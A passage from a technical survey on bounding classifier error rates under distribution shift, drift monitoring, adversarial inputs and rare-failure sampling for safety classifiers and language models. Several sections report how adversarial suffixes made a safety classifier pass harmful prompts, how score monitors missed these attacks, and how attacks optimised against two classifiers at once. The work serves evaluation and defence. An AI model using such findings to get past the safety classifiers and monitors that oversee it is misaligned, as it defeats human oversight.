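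Comparing the final network with a fold network on unlabelled states suits verification problems in which inputs are easy to generate and only the oracle is slow. Suppose a fold network trained on 4,000 of 5,000 labelled states makes no errors on the other 1,000, a fold chosen in advance. If each of the two bounds below may fail with probability 2.5%, for a total of δ = 5%, the fold network's error rate is at most 0.37%. If it disagrees with the final network on 20 of 100,000 unlabelled states, their disagreement rate is at most 0.031%. The final network, trained on all 5,000 labels, therefore has an error rate of at most 0.40%, the sum of the two bounds.

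## When test and deployment distributions differ

Each bound so far limits the error rate on the distribution that supplied the labelled inputs. It carries over to the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use, only if the two are the same. Even when they seem to match closely, this is an assumption. *ShiftGuard* calibrates on images from the CIFAR-10 training pool and evaluates on the official CIFAR-10 test set. The two sets nominally share one distribution, but accuracy can still differ between such sets, and the paper's experiments cannot verify that the images are i.i.d.

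### Three ways to sample states

In reachability problems, engineers choose the test distribution themselves. Phan and colleagues describe three choices. Uniform sampling suits a system that a disturbance might push into any state. It produces few unsafe states when these are rare, so balanced sampling draws equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. To get safe states, the engineer samples uniformly and keeps those the oracle confirms are safe. To get unsafe states, the engineer starts from a state that already violates the requirement and simulates the system backwards in time, picking at random among the possible mode changes. Dynamics-aware sampling explores random trajectories from the system's normal initial region and weights each state by how often the trajectories visit it. Phan and colleagues suggest it for a monitor that runs alongside the system.

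The table compares their default network on uniform states and on visited states, with 10,000 test states in each case.

| System | Accuracy, uniform states | Accuracy, visited states | Errors, uniform → visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 99.81% | 99.91% | 19 → 9 |
| Inverted pendulum | 99.98% | 99.93% | 2 → 7 |
| Quadcopter | 99.83% | 99.84% | 17 → 16 |
| Cruise control | 99.95% | 99.14% | 5 → 86 |
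| Helicopter | 98.49% | 98.77% | 151 → 123 |
| Engine air-fuel control (powertrain) | 96.68% | 100% | 332 → 0 |

Phan and colleagues call the accuracies on uniformly sampled and visited states comparable, and in percentage points most of them are. But the cruise-control network's error rate was 17 times as high on visited states. It misclassified five of 10,000 uniformly sampled states, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.11% on its error rate for that distribution, and it misclassified 0.86% of visited states. The engine network was more accurate on visited states, and Phan and colleagues infer that this is because the running engine mostly visits states that are easy to classify.

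The training data also changed. Half of the 20,000 training states for the visited-state column were visited states, so the two columns describe different networks. Phan and colleagues do not report how the original networks did on visited states, so the table can't separate the effect of the new test distribution from that of the new training mix. The visited distribution is also only an estimate. It depends on the assumed initial region and on random choices between transitions, and a driver who brakes more often than the simulation does would visit other states.

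### When unsafe inputs become rarer

A balanced test set gives good estimates of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but it misrepresents how often unsafe inputs occur in deployment. Suppose a classifier has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% each on balanced data, and that one input in 10,000 is unsafe in deployment. Among 10 million inputs, the classifier flags 998 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 19,998 of the 9,999,000 safe ones. About 95% of its alarms are therefore false, compared with 0.2% on the test set. Its accuracy is 99.8% in both settings, so an engineer who monitors only accuracy will not notice the increase in the share of false alarms.

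To recombine the class-wise rates for a known share π of unsafe inputs, let m be the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate:

error rate = π × m + (1 − π) × f

false share of alarms = (1 − π) × f / ( (1 − π) × f + π × (1 − m) ).

| Share of inputs that are unsafe | False share of alarms, with m = f = 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

Bounds on the two error rates combine in the same way. If the balanced set holds 5,000 states of each class and the classifier makes 10 errors on each, then with 95% confidence both error rates are at most 0.37%. At one unsafe input in 10,000, the joint false-negative probability is then at most about 4 in 10 million, but up to 97% of alarms may be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, and certifying that rate takes 29,956 safe inputs with no false alarms. If the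 engineer knows only a range for π, the highest error rate occurs at one end of the range, because the formula is linear in π.

The correction assumes that only the mix of classes changes and that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Balanced sampling can break this assumption. Backward simulation may not reach all unsafe states equally often, so the miss rate measured on its samples may differ from the miss rate on the unsafe states the system visits in operation.

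The same arithmetic works for groups other than safe and unsafe. If every group of inputs has its own error bound, the error rate under any new mix of the groups is at most the largest bound. Bounding every group takes many labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, consider a classifier that answers only when it seems reliable and has a true error rate of 5% on the inputs it answers. With a failure probability of 5%, one group needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying that the error rate is below 10%. If fifty groups share the same total failure probability, each needs 450, or 22,500 in all.

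### When the change is known

Sometimes the engineer knows exactly how the input distribution will change. If the correct label of each input stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. In a reachability problem, the model determines the label of each state, so the labels stay the same as long as the system does not change. They no longer hold if the car later tows a trailer. For a guardrail, the labels stop being correct when the operator revises the policy, and they then need replacing.

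Under covariate shift the engineer can weight each test input by the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the probability density of x under the test distribution and q its density in deployment. The average of w(x) over the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, counting zero for the others, then estimates the error rate in deployment.

Suppose a network makes 10 errors on 10,000 uniformly sampled states, an error rate of 0.1%. All 10 errors fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. This region contains one tenth of the test states, but the system spends half its time there in deployment. Dividing each region's share of deployment by its share of the test gives weights of 0.5/0.1 = 5 near the boundary and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 elsewhere. The weighted error rate is 10 × 5/10,000 = 0.5%.

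Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted inputs dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of independent deployment inputs that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (mean of w²).

Here the mean squared weight is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 2.78, so 10,000 states give about the same precision as 3,600 independent deployment states. But this formula is accurate only if errors are unrelated to the weights. In the example every error has weight 5, so the weighted estimate has the same variance as one from 2,000 independent deployment states.

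A weighted error count doesn't follow the binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to it. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) restores the exact bound by rejection sampling. The method keeps each labelled input with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The kept inputs are an i.i.d. sample from the deployment distribution, with an expected size of n/b. In the example, the engineer keeps all 1,000 states near the boundary and about one in nine of the others, 2,000 in total. With 10 errors among them, the 95% bound is 0.85%, compared with 0.17% for the uniform distribution. If the 10 errors had been spread evenly over the states, about two would have been kept, and the bound would be about 0.31%.

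A cruder bound requires only b. No set of inputs is more than b times as probable in deployment as in testing, so the deployment error rate is at most b × ε. This again gives 5 × 0.17% = 0.85%, because all the errors in the example lie where the weight is largest.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which the largest weight is far greater than the mean squared weight. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of the deployment population, and nothing else changes. The subgroup's weight is about 21 and every other weight is 0.99. Rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the data, although the mean squared weight is 1.2. Pournaderi proves that any method that sets a threshold from the scores incurs an unavoidable penalty given by the mean squared weight. His own method keeps every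 data point, and its worst-case penalty is the average weight over the part of the deployment population where errors could do most damage. For a target error rate of 5%, that part is the 5% with the largest weights, and its average weight is 5.2. For a target of 1%, which is closer to what verification needs, that part consists entirely of the subgroup, so the average weight is about 21.

These methods all need the importance weights, which engineers often estimate from unlabelled inputs. Park and colleagues account for the estimation error by giving each weight an interval and taking the worst case within the intervals. The weight estimates tend to become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows.

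No weight helps where the test distribution has no inputs at all. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers classifiers that may decline some inputs but must answer at least a share β of them, with an error rate of at most ε on those they answer. If the share of deployment inputs from unsampled territory exceeds

1 − (1 − ε) × β,

no valid procedure can certify the classifier with probability above δ. For ε = 1% and β = 95% the limit is 5.95%. The reason is that the classifier must then answer some of the unfamiliar inputs, and it could be wrong on all of them without any labelled data showing it. A classifier that has to answer everything reaches the limit as soon as the unfamiliar share exceeds ε itself.

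### When only the size of the change is known

If the engineer can't say how the distribution will change but can limit by how much, a worst-case correction is available. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The classifier is wrong" is an event, so

error rate under Q ≤ error rate under P + TV(P, Q).

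The distance between the test and deployment distributions must be measured over inputs and labels jointly, unless the labelling is the same in both. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* proves the same inequality for false alarms, with the bound capped at 1.

The added term is usually much larger than the certified error. In the boundary example, the region near the boundary goes from 10% of the inputs to 50%, so the total variation distance is 40%. The bound rises from the certified 0.17% to 40.2%, while weighting gave 0.85% for the same change. Even if only one deployment input in 100 is of a kind absent from the test, the distance is at least 1% and the bound is at least 1.17%. To keep the added term no larger than the certified error, an engineer must show that at most 0.17% of the probability has moved.

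The correction is so large because it allows for a classifier whose errors fall exactly where the probability increases most, and it ignores how small the test error is. If both distributions are known, the limit can be tighter. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) studies the Lorenz diagram, which plots the probability of each possible event under one distribution against its probability under the other. With the test distribution on the horizontal axis, the highest point above a given test error is the largest deployment error compatible with it. In the boundary example, a test error of 0.17% allows a deployment error of at most 0.85%.

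The distance is also hard to measure. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that total variation tends to be very large and is difficult to estimate from finite samples. Two samples of a thousand documents will probably share no document even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing them directly can't distinguish a distance of 0 from a distance of 1. The paper on AI-text screening concludes that a small deployment sample cannot by itself certify a limit on the distance when documents may be of any kind. The limit has to come from some justified assumption.

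### Detecting drift after deployment

Operators who can neither predict nor limit the change in distribution can monitor for it. Labels are seldom available in real time, so most monitors track something that doesn't require them, such as the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a monitor on four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The alarm threshold was set using 50 streams with no change in distribution.

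Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones: paraphrases, text mixing languages, long wrapped prompts, real jailbreaks, or prompts with an optimised adversarial suffix. The monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs. An alarm counted as valid only if the monitor raised none before the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm came after about 40 prompts on average. All the other runs also ended in an alarm, but it either came too early or was also raised on the unchanged stream. The test was easy in one respect, since the altered prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were not. Leong says the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

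Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed in creative writing, code and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for toxicity moderation, combines global drift signals with signals about harmful content and the model's own risk, because a statistically detectable shift need not make a classifier less safe.

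Leong then tried to restore the guarantee. After each alarm, the system re-estimated the density ratios and recomputed its conformal prediction sets, which should contain the correct label 90% of the time. This did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the ratios separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every calibration input received the same minimum weight. For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased prompts, coverage (the share of sets containing the correct label) was 17.5% without the correction and 19% with it. The weights were equal, so the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would have given an operator no sign of the problem. Coverage for DeBERTa, a smaller classifier, rose from 39.5% to 78.5%, still short of the target. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions first raised Llama Guard's coverage on jailbreak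 prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test this remedy on any other kind of change.

Poor ratio estimates were only part of the problem. The calibration set contained only harmless prompts, while every prompt after the change was labelled harmful. Such labelled data contain no examples of the errors that matter, a situation close to the unsampled regions in *Certify or Refuse*.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor something closer to the error rate. They train small probes on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong, with separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The monitor raises an alarm when low estimates become persistently more frequent than in clean traffic. In the tests, the share of traffic from a new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised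 an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items of the new category had passed through. It also gave 14 false alarms in 90 clean runs. A plain monitor of the classifier's scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%, and gave no false alarms.

After an alarm, the operator labels fresh items and refits the probes, which can overturn the classifier's verdicts. This repair passed the acceptance test in 79 of 100 episodes within a budget of 1,500 labels, and in 87 with every available label. The other 13 failed at any audit size. To pass, a repair had to leave the share of violations caught and the share of safe items blocked each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift, measured on 300 held-out items. The measured catch rate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so passing the test is weaker evidence than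 the bounds in the earlier sections. Sandoval and Topcu also ran campaigns one after another, adding each new category to the reference traffic after a repair. Two of the later campaigns set off no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful material, so there was no audit to show whether the classifier was failing.

Labels remove much of this uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the deployed model's error rate directly, combining a few human labels with many from another model. This shortened the time to an alarm when the questions became harder, and more accurate labelling models helped more. Where the oracle is merely slow, as in reachability, the engineer can record the states the monitor meets and label a random sample overnight. If the system's use has not changed since and the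 recorded states are far enough apart to count as independent, 299 sampled states without an error give a new error bound of 1%.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A test-set bound holds only if inputs are chosen without regard to the classifier's errors, but an adversary searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If a guardrail has a true error rate of 0.1% and an attacker finds one prompt that it wrongly passes, the attacker can send only that prompt, which makes the error rate on the attacker's inputs 100%. In the corrections above, the density ratio then has no useful upper limit and the total variation distance is close to 1.

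If a classifier's error rate is 0.1%, an attacker who draws prompts at random from the test distribution would need 1,000 attempts on average to find an error. Directed search is far quicker. Phan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising candidates, to look for unsafe states that their networks called safe. On the neuron, quadcopter and helicopter models, the search at first found hundreds or thousands of these states per round, although the neuron and quadcopter networks had wrongly called only 0.12% and 0.04% of balanced test states safe. After five to ten rounds of retraining on these states, the search found no more. On the engine model, it still found about 70 per round. After 150 rounds, the share of all states that the engine network wrongly called safe had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, while the share it wrongly called unsafe had risen from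 0.48% to 2.89%.

Monitoring the attacked classifier's scores does not help much either. Leong took suffixes that made DeBERTa pass harmful prompts and streamed the prompts through a monitor of its scores, which missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The attack had lowered the scores to the range typical of harmless prompts. Checking for disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard, which the attacker had not targeted, worked better and exposed 37 of 49 such prompts. But an attacker with full access to both classifiers can optimise against both. In a separate test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, this succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first flagged.

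An engineer can still get a bound by making the attack part of the sampling procedure. The engineer fixes the attack method and its search budget, runs it on randomly chosen harmful prompts, and counts the successes. Leong's suffix attack changed DeBERTa's classification of 47 of 100 prompts from unsafe to safe. If those prompts were a random sample, the attack's true success rate is at most about 56% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the same attack with the same budget, because a better method would again produce inputs from a different distribution.

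## Sampling designs for rare errors

An attacker searches for errors, but a random test set contains them only at the rate they occur. When errors are rare, the classifier gets almost every labelled input right, and the number of labels needed to bound the error rate by ε grows as 1/ε. By the zero-error formula, a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million random inputs with no errors. An engineer can learn more from each label by choosing which inputs to label and correcting the estimate for that choice.

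### Where random testing stalls

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not feasibly show that software is reliable enough to fly airliners. A common target was at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also considers having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but only if the versions fail independently, and checking that takes as much testing as before.

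Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

This probability is one half when s = t, so a system that has run for a year without errors has an even chance of running a second year without errors. Its chance of running another 1,000 years without errors is about 1 in 1,000.

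### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur carries the argument over to harmful outputs of language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n prompts is more probable under the lower rate, and it moves the odds towards that rate by the factor

[ (1 − p/2) / (1 − p) ]^n.

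The table shows how many prompts, all answered harmlessly, move the odds by a given factor. For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench suite, the factor is 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1% and 1.03 if p is 0.01%.

| Harm rate p | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

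A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the number of prompts in the last column. The largest suite in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every factor at a harm rate of 1% but only for a factor of 2 at 0.1%. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, even a factor of 2 is unattainable for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

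Finding one harmful output can be stronger evidence than finding none. With 520 prompts and a higher rate of p = 0.1%, finding one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5, while finding none divides them by 1.3. With p = 1%, about five harmful outputs are expected at the higher rate, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate.

These figures treat the prompts as independent trials. Prompts written from shared templates provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, and an expert who adapts each attempt to the last answer has run only one trial, regardless of the number of prompts. But one such campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of independent prompts. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 9, the same increase as from 4,400 clean prompts at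 p = 0.1%. If it would succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. A laboratory would have to measure the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to be unsafe, and according to the paper almost none report it.

### Stratified sampling

The inputs on which a classifier is likely to err are often easy to recognise. A neural network's output near the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" is a warning sign, and reading it costs no label. Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, called strata, by some such sign, labels a random sample from each, and recombines the results:

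estimated error rate = Σ wⱼ × kⱼ / nⱼ.

Here wⱼ is the share of all inputs in stratum j, which the engineer can find from unlabelled inputs, and kⱼ is the number of errors among the nⱼ labelled inputs in that stratum.

Suppose a network has a true error rate of 0.1%. Its output is doubtful for 2% of states, where its error rate is 4.5%. On the other 98% the rate is about 0.01%, so the doubtful states account for 90% of the errors. A random sample of 10,000 states contains about 10 errors, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.032 percentage points, a third of the error rate. Labelling 5,000 doubtful states and 5,000 others cuts the standard error to 0.015 points, which would take about 43,000 labels with random sampling. The best split gives each group, or stratum, labels in proportion to wⱼ × √( pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ), where wⱼ is its share of all states and pⱼ is its error rate. This split puts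 about 30% of the labels on the doubtful states and is as precise as a random sample of about 51,000, but it requires knowing the error rates in advance.

Stratification improves the error bound far less than it improves the estimate. Suppose the test finds 225 errors in the doubtful stratum and none in the other. With δ = 5% split equally, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are 5.1% and 0.074%, which combine to 0.02 × 5.1% + 0.98 × 0.074% ≈ 0.17%. A random sample of 10,000 with 10 errors gives the same bound. Much of the stratified bound comes from the stratum where the network made no errors, because 5,000 error-free samples are too few to establish that the rate there is as low as 0.01%. The 1/ε rule still applies in the part of the input space that looks harmless. If formal methods could prove the network correct there, the bound would fall to about 0.1%.

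### Importance sampling

Importance sampling works without separate groups. The engineer draws inputs from a proposal distribution q, which favours inputs likely to be errors, and gives each one the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p is the distribution that the error rate refers to. This is the same ratio that corrects for a changed deployment distribution, except that here the engineer causes the change on purpose. The estimate is the average over all N draws of w(x) for the errors and zero for the correct answers. It is unbiased, because an input drawn ten times too often counts a tenth as much, provided that q gives some probability to every input on which the classifier can err.

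A proposal that almost never visits some region produces an enormous weight when it does, and one such draw can swamp the average. The standard remedy mixes the original distribution back in. If s is the distribution focused on likely errors and α its share of the draws, then

q(x) = α × s(x) + (1 − α) × p(x), so w(x) ≤ 1/(1 − α).

If s draws only doubtful states for the same network and α = 50%, then 51% of the draws are doubtful states, with weight 0.02/0.51 ≈ 0.04, and the rest have weight 0.98/0.49 = 2. Among 10,000 draws there are about 230 errors of weight 0.04 and occasionally one of weight 2. The variance is again about 4.3 times lower than with random sampling. It would be 26 times lower if all the errors were in the doubtful region. A proposal that covers 90% of the errors therefore loses most of the benefit, because the rare errors outside the region have a large weight and contribute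 most of the variance.

### A bound for weighted samples

Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to weighted errors, so Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, adapt an inequality that uses the observed variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

ε = Z̄ + √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / N ) + 7 × ln(2/δ) × W / ( 3(N − 1) ),

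where Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted errors and W = 1/(1 − α) the largest possible weight.

In the example, with N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the three terms are about 0.10%, 0.04% and 0.17%. Their sum, 0.31%, is worse than the 0.17% from a plain random sample because of the last term. That term equals 17/N here even if no error turns up, whereas a plain random sample with no errors gives a bound of 3/N. The last term becomes negligible only for large N. With ten million draws, the weighted bound is 0.1015% and the plain one 0.1017%. Even then, the 4.3-fold reduction in the estimate's variance barely improves the bound, partly because the inequality is looser than the exact binomial calculation.

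Dietrich and colleagues use the method to check sets of starting states from which a system is supposed to meet its requirements. Engineers compute such sets from simplified models, so some of the states fail in a more faithful simulation. Dietrich and colleagues simulate states near the suspected boundary between success and failure, fit a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions) to the outcomes, and draw a convex shape around the region it predicts will fail. They use the uniform distribution on that shape as s.

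In their car-following test, they computed the safe set assuming hard braking of 8 m/s² and then simulated a car that brakes at 3 m/s². The true failure rate, from 100 million simulations, was 0.845%. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly as 1/N, while the gap for the plain bound shrank roughly as 1/√N. In the second test, a quadrotor with twelve variables had to stay within a band of heights. With a million simulations, α = 15% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the plain bound 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. Failures in both tests are too common to count as rare in this subject. The learned region missed some of the quadrotor's failures, which explains why the weighted bound was only slightly tighter and why they chose α cautiously.

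### Monitoring classifiers with few labels

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two designs for classifiers already in use. They divide the incoming inputs into strata by simple features, allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and draw inputs within it with a probability that rises with a score such as the classifier's uncertainty. All the labels come in one batch, as when a team sends work to annotators.

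They compared designs by relative efficiency, the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 2 means the design needs half as many labels as random sampling.

| Dataset (error rate) | Labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (0.99%) | 100 | no gain | below 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | not stated | 0.92 | 1.65 |
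| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Smaller digits set (3.78%) | 80 | not stated | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling because its proposal favoured the wrong cases, and adding strata corrected this. On the smaller digits set, adding strata gave worse results. Both results are consistent with the theory, since combining the two methods beats stratified sampling alone only if the weighting reduces the variance on average across the strata.

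Even with the ninefold gain on MNIST, 100 labels give an estimate only about as accurate as 900 would without the design, which leaves a standard error of about a third of a percentage point on an error rate of 1%. These gains are also in the average accuracy of an estimate, and the design gives no error bound at a stated confidence.

### Rare failures of language models

Random sampling takes about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value. Several methods from 2026 are designed to need fewer runs.

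Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each. For most model-problem pairs, the failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method runs the model on random versions, shifts the proposal distribution towards the values that appeared in failures, and repeats this ten times. The final proposal includes some of the original distribution to keep the importance weights bounded.

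The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when each answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With a vote of four attempts on the same problem, the saving was 1.06-fold. Many of the other savings were between one- and fivefold. Voting removes random slips and leaves systematic mistakes, which a proposal can target. Kim and colleagues report only settings in which about 99% of their 99% intervals contained the true rate, so the reported savings are also a favourable selection. They checked this against a near-exact rate from a billion resampled answers. An engineer with a new model has no such reference, and the intervals use the normal approximation, which is unreliable when a few large weights dominate.

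*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random sampling from a model produces a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample answers from the copy and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is a product over all the answer's tokens, so small differences between the models compound. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models and by switching back to the original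 after the first few tokens.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, so it cannot check rates far below one in 10,000. The paper nevertheless reports a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Such a low estimate is reliable only if the unsafe copy produces every kind of harmful answer that the original can give. One of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of the same request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

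Two other methods don't need a separate unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but pause at intervals to group the partly written answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. They copy answers in the likelier groups that have few answers and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it noisier.

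*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into stages, each with a probability of about one tenth given the one before. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes five stages, or 100,000 samples at 20,000 per stage, instead of ten million. For jailbreaks, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method's guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but a safety engineer needs a limit on how far it can fall below, because underestimating the risk is the dangerous mistake.

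### When the proposal misses a region

Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 0.1%, of which 0.05% comes from a region A that the engineer knows about and 0.05% from a region B that nobody suspects. The proposal takes 90% of its draws from A, where the classifier gets half the inputs wrong, and 10% from the original distribution. Out of 2,000 draws, 200 come from the original distribution, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them is an error from B.

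In that case the estimate is 0.050%, with a normal 95% interval of plus or minus 0.002%. The interval is narrow because about 900 errors from A all have the same small weight, and it excludes the true rate of 0.1% by a wide margin. In the remaining 10% of cases, a single error from B with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.55%. The method is unbiased because these outcomes average to 0.1%, but nine users in ten get a narrow interval around half the true rate.

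The bound of Dietrich and colleagues remains valid. Its last term contains the largest possible weight, here 10, and the resulting bound of 4.4% is too loose to be useful. A plain random sample of 2,000 with the expected two errors gives a bound of 0.31%. If the proposal included no share of the original distribution, it would never sample B, and no formula could repair the estimate. A cautious engineer therefore reserves some labels for a plain random test and reports its Clopper–Pearson bound next to the weighted estimate.

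### Hunting errors and measuring them

A search for errors can look like importance sampling, but it does not produce an error rate. For example, Phan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to find false negatives for retraining. The algorithm has full access to the network, searches for states where the network's output differs most from the true label, and keeps only the false negatives.

Importance sampling needs the probability q(x) of drawing each input, and a genetic algorithm doesn't supply one because the inputs it returns depend on its search path. The roughly 70 false negatives it kept finding per round on the engine model therefore do not show how common such states are. Phan and colleagues estimated that by testing the network on 10,000 separately sampled states after each round.

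Phan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, repeated search and retraining ends with no false negatives. The theorem assumes that the network always learns to label the unsafe training states correctly and that the search always finds a false negative if one exists. The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and a genetic algorithm cannot guarantee it. The proof also applies the VC bound to the growing training set, but that bound requires i.i.d. samples, and the search adds states because the network mislabels them. A search that finds no false negatives is a good sign, but it does not bound the probability of one. If 10,000 fresh random states then contain no false negatives either, the joint false-negative probability is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence.

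Errors found by a search can still be used to choose where to put the proposal distribution. Dietrich and colleagues use exploratory simulations only to shape the region, then compute the bound from new draws with known probabilities.

### A fixed error rate over many decisions

A classifier with a low error rate can still make many errors in deployment because it makes so many decisions. A monitor that checks a car's state ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in eight hours. If its joint false-negative probability is 0.03%, it misses 86 unsafe states in that time on average. The expected number of errors is the error rate times the number of decisions, even when the decisions depend on one another, as long as each input follows the tested distribution. The chance of at least one error is never more than this product, and for N independent decisions with error rate ε it is 1 − (1 −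 ε)^N. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. On average, one output a day is harmful, and if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output on any given day is 63%.

To keep the chance of any error in a million decisions below 1%, an engineer needs an error rate of about one in 100 million. Certifying that rate by random testing takes about 300 million labeled samples, all classified correctly.

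Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers what such a requirement costs in usefulness. A system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a classifier acts as a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let a be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change (Scrivens writes δ for it). If the sum of a over all steps may not exceed a fixed budget, a has to shrink as the number of steps grows, and a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe changes. Suppose that the gate's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie Δ standard deviations apart. Then the best possible gate accepts a share

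Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) + Δ )

of the safe changes, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a million steps, a budget of 1 and Δ = 1, a is one in a million and the gate accepts 0.0087% of the safe changes, about 87 in a million. Scrivens sets this against a formal verifier that accepts half of the safe changes, 500,000, and no unsafe ones.

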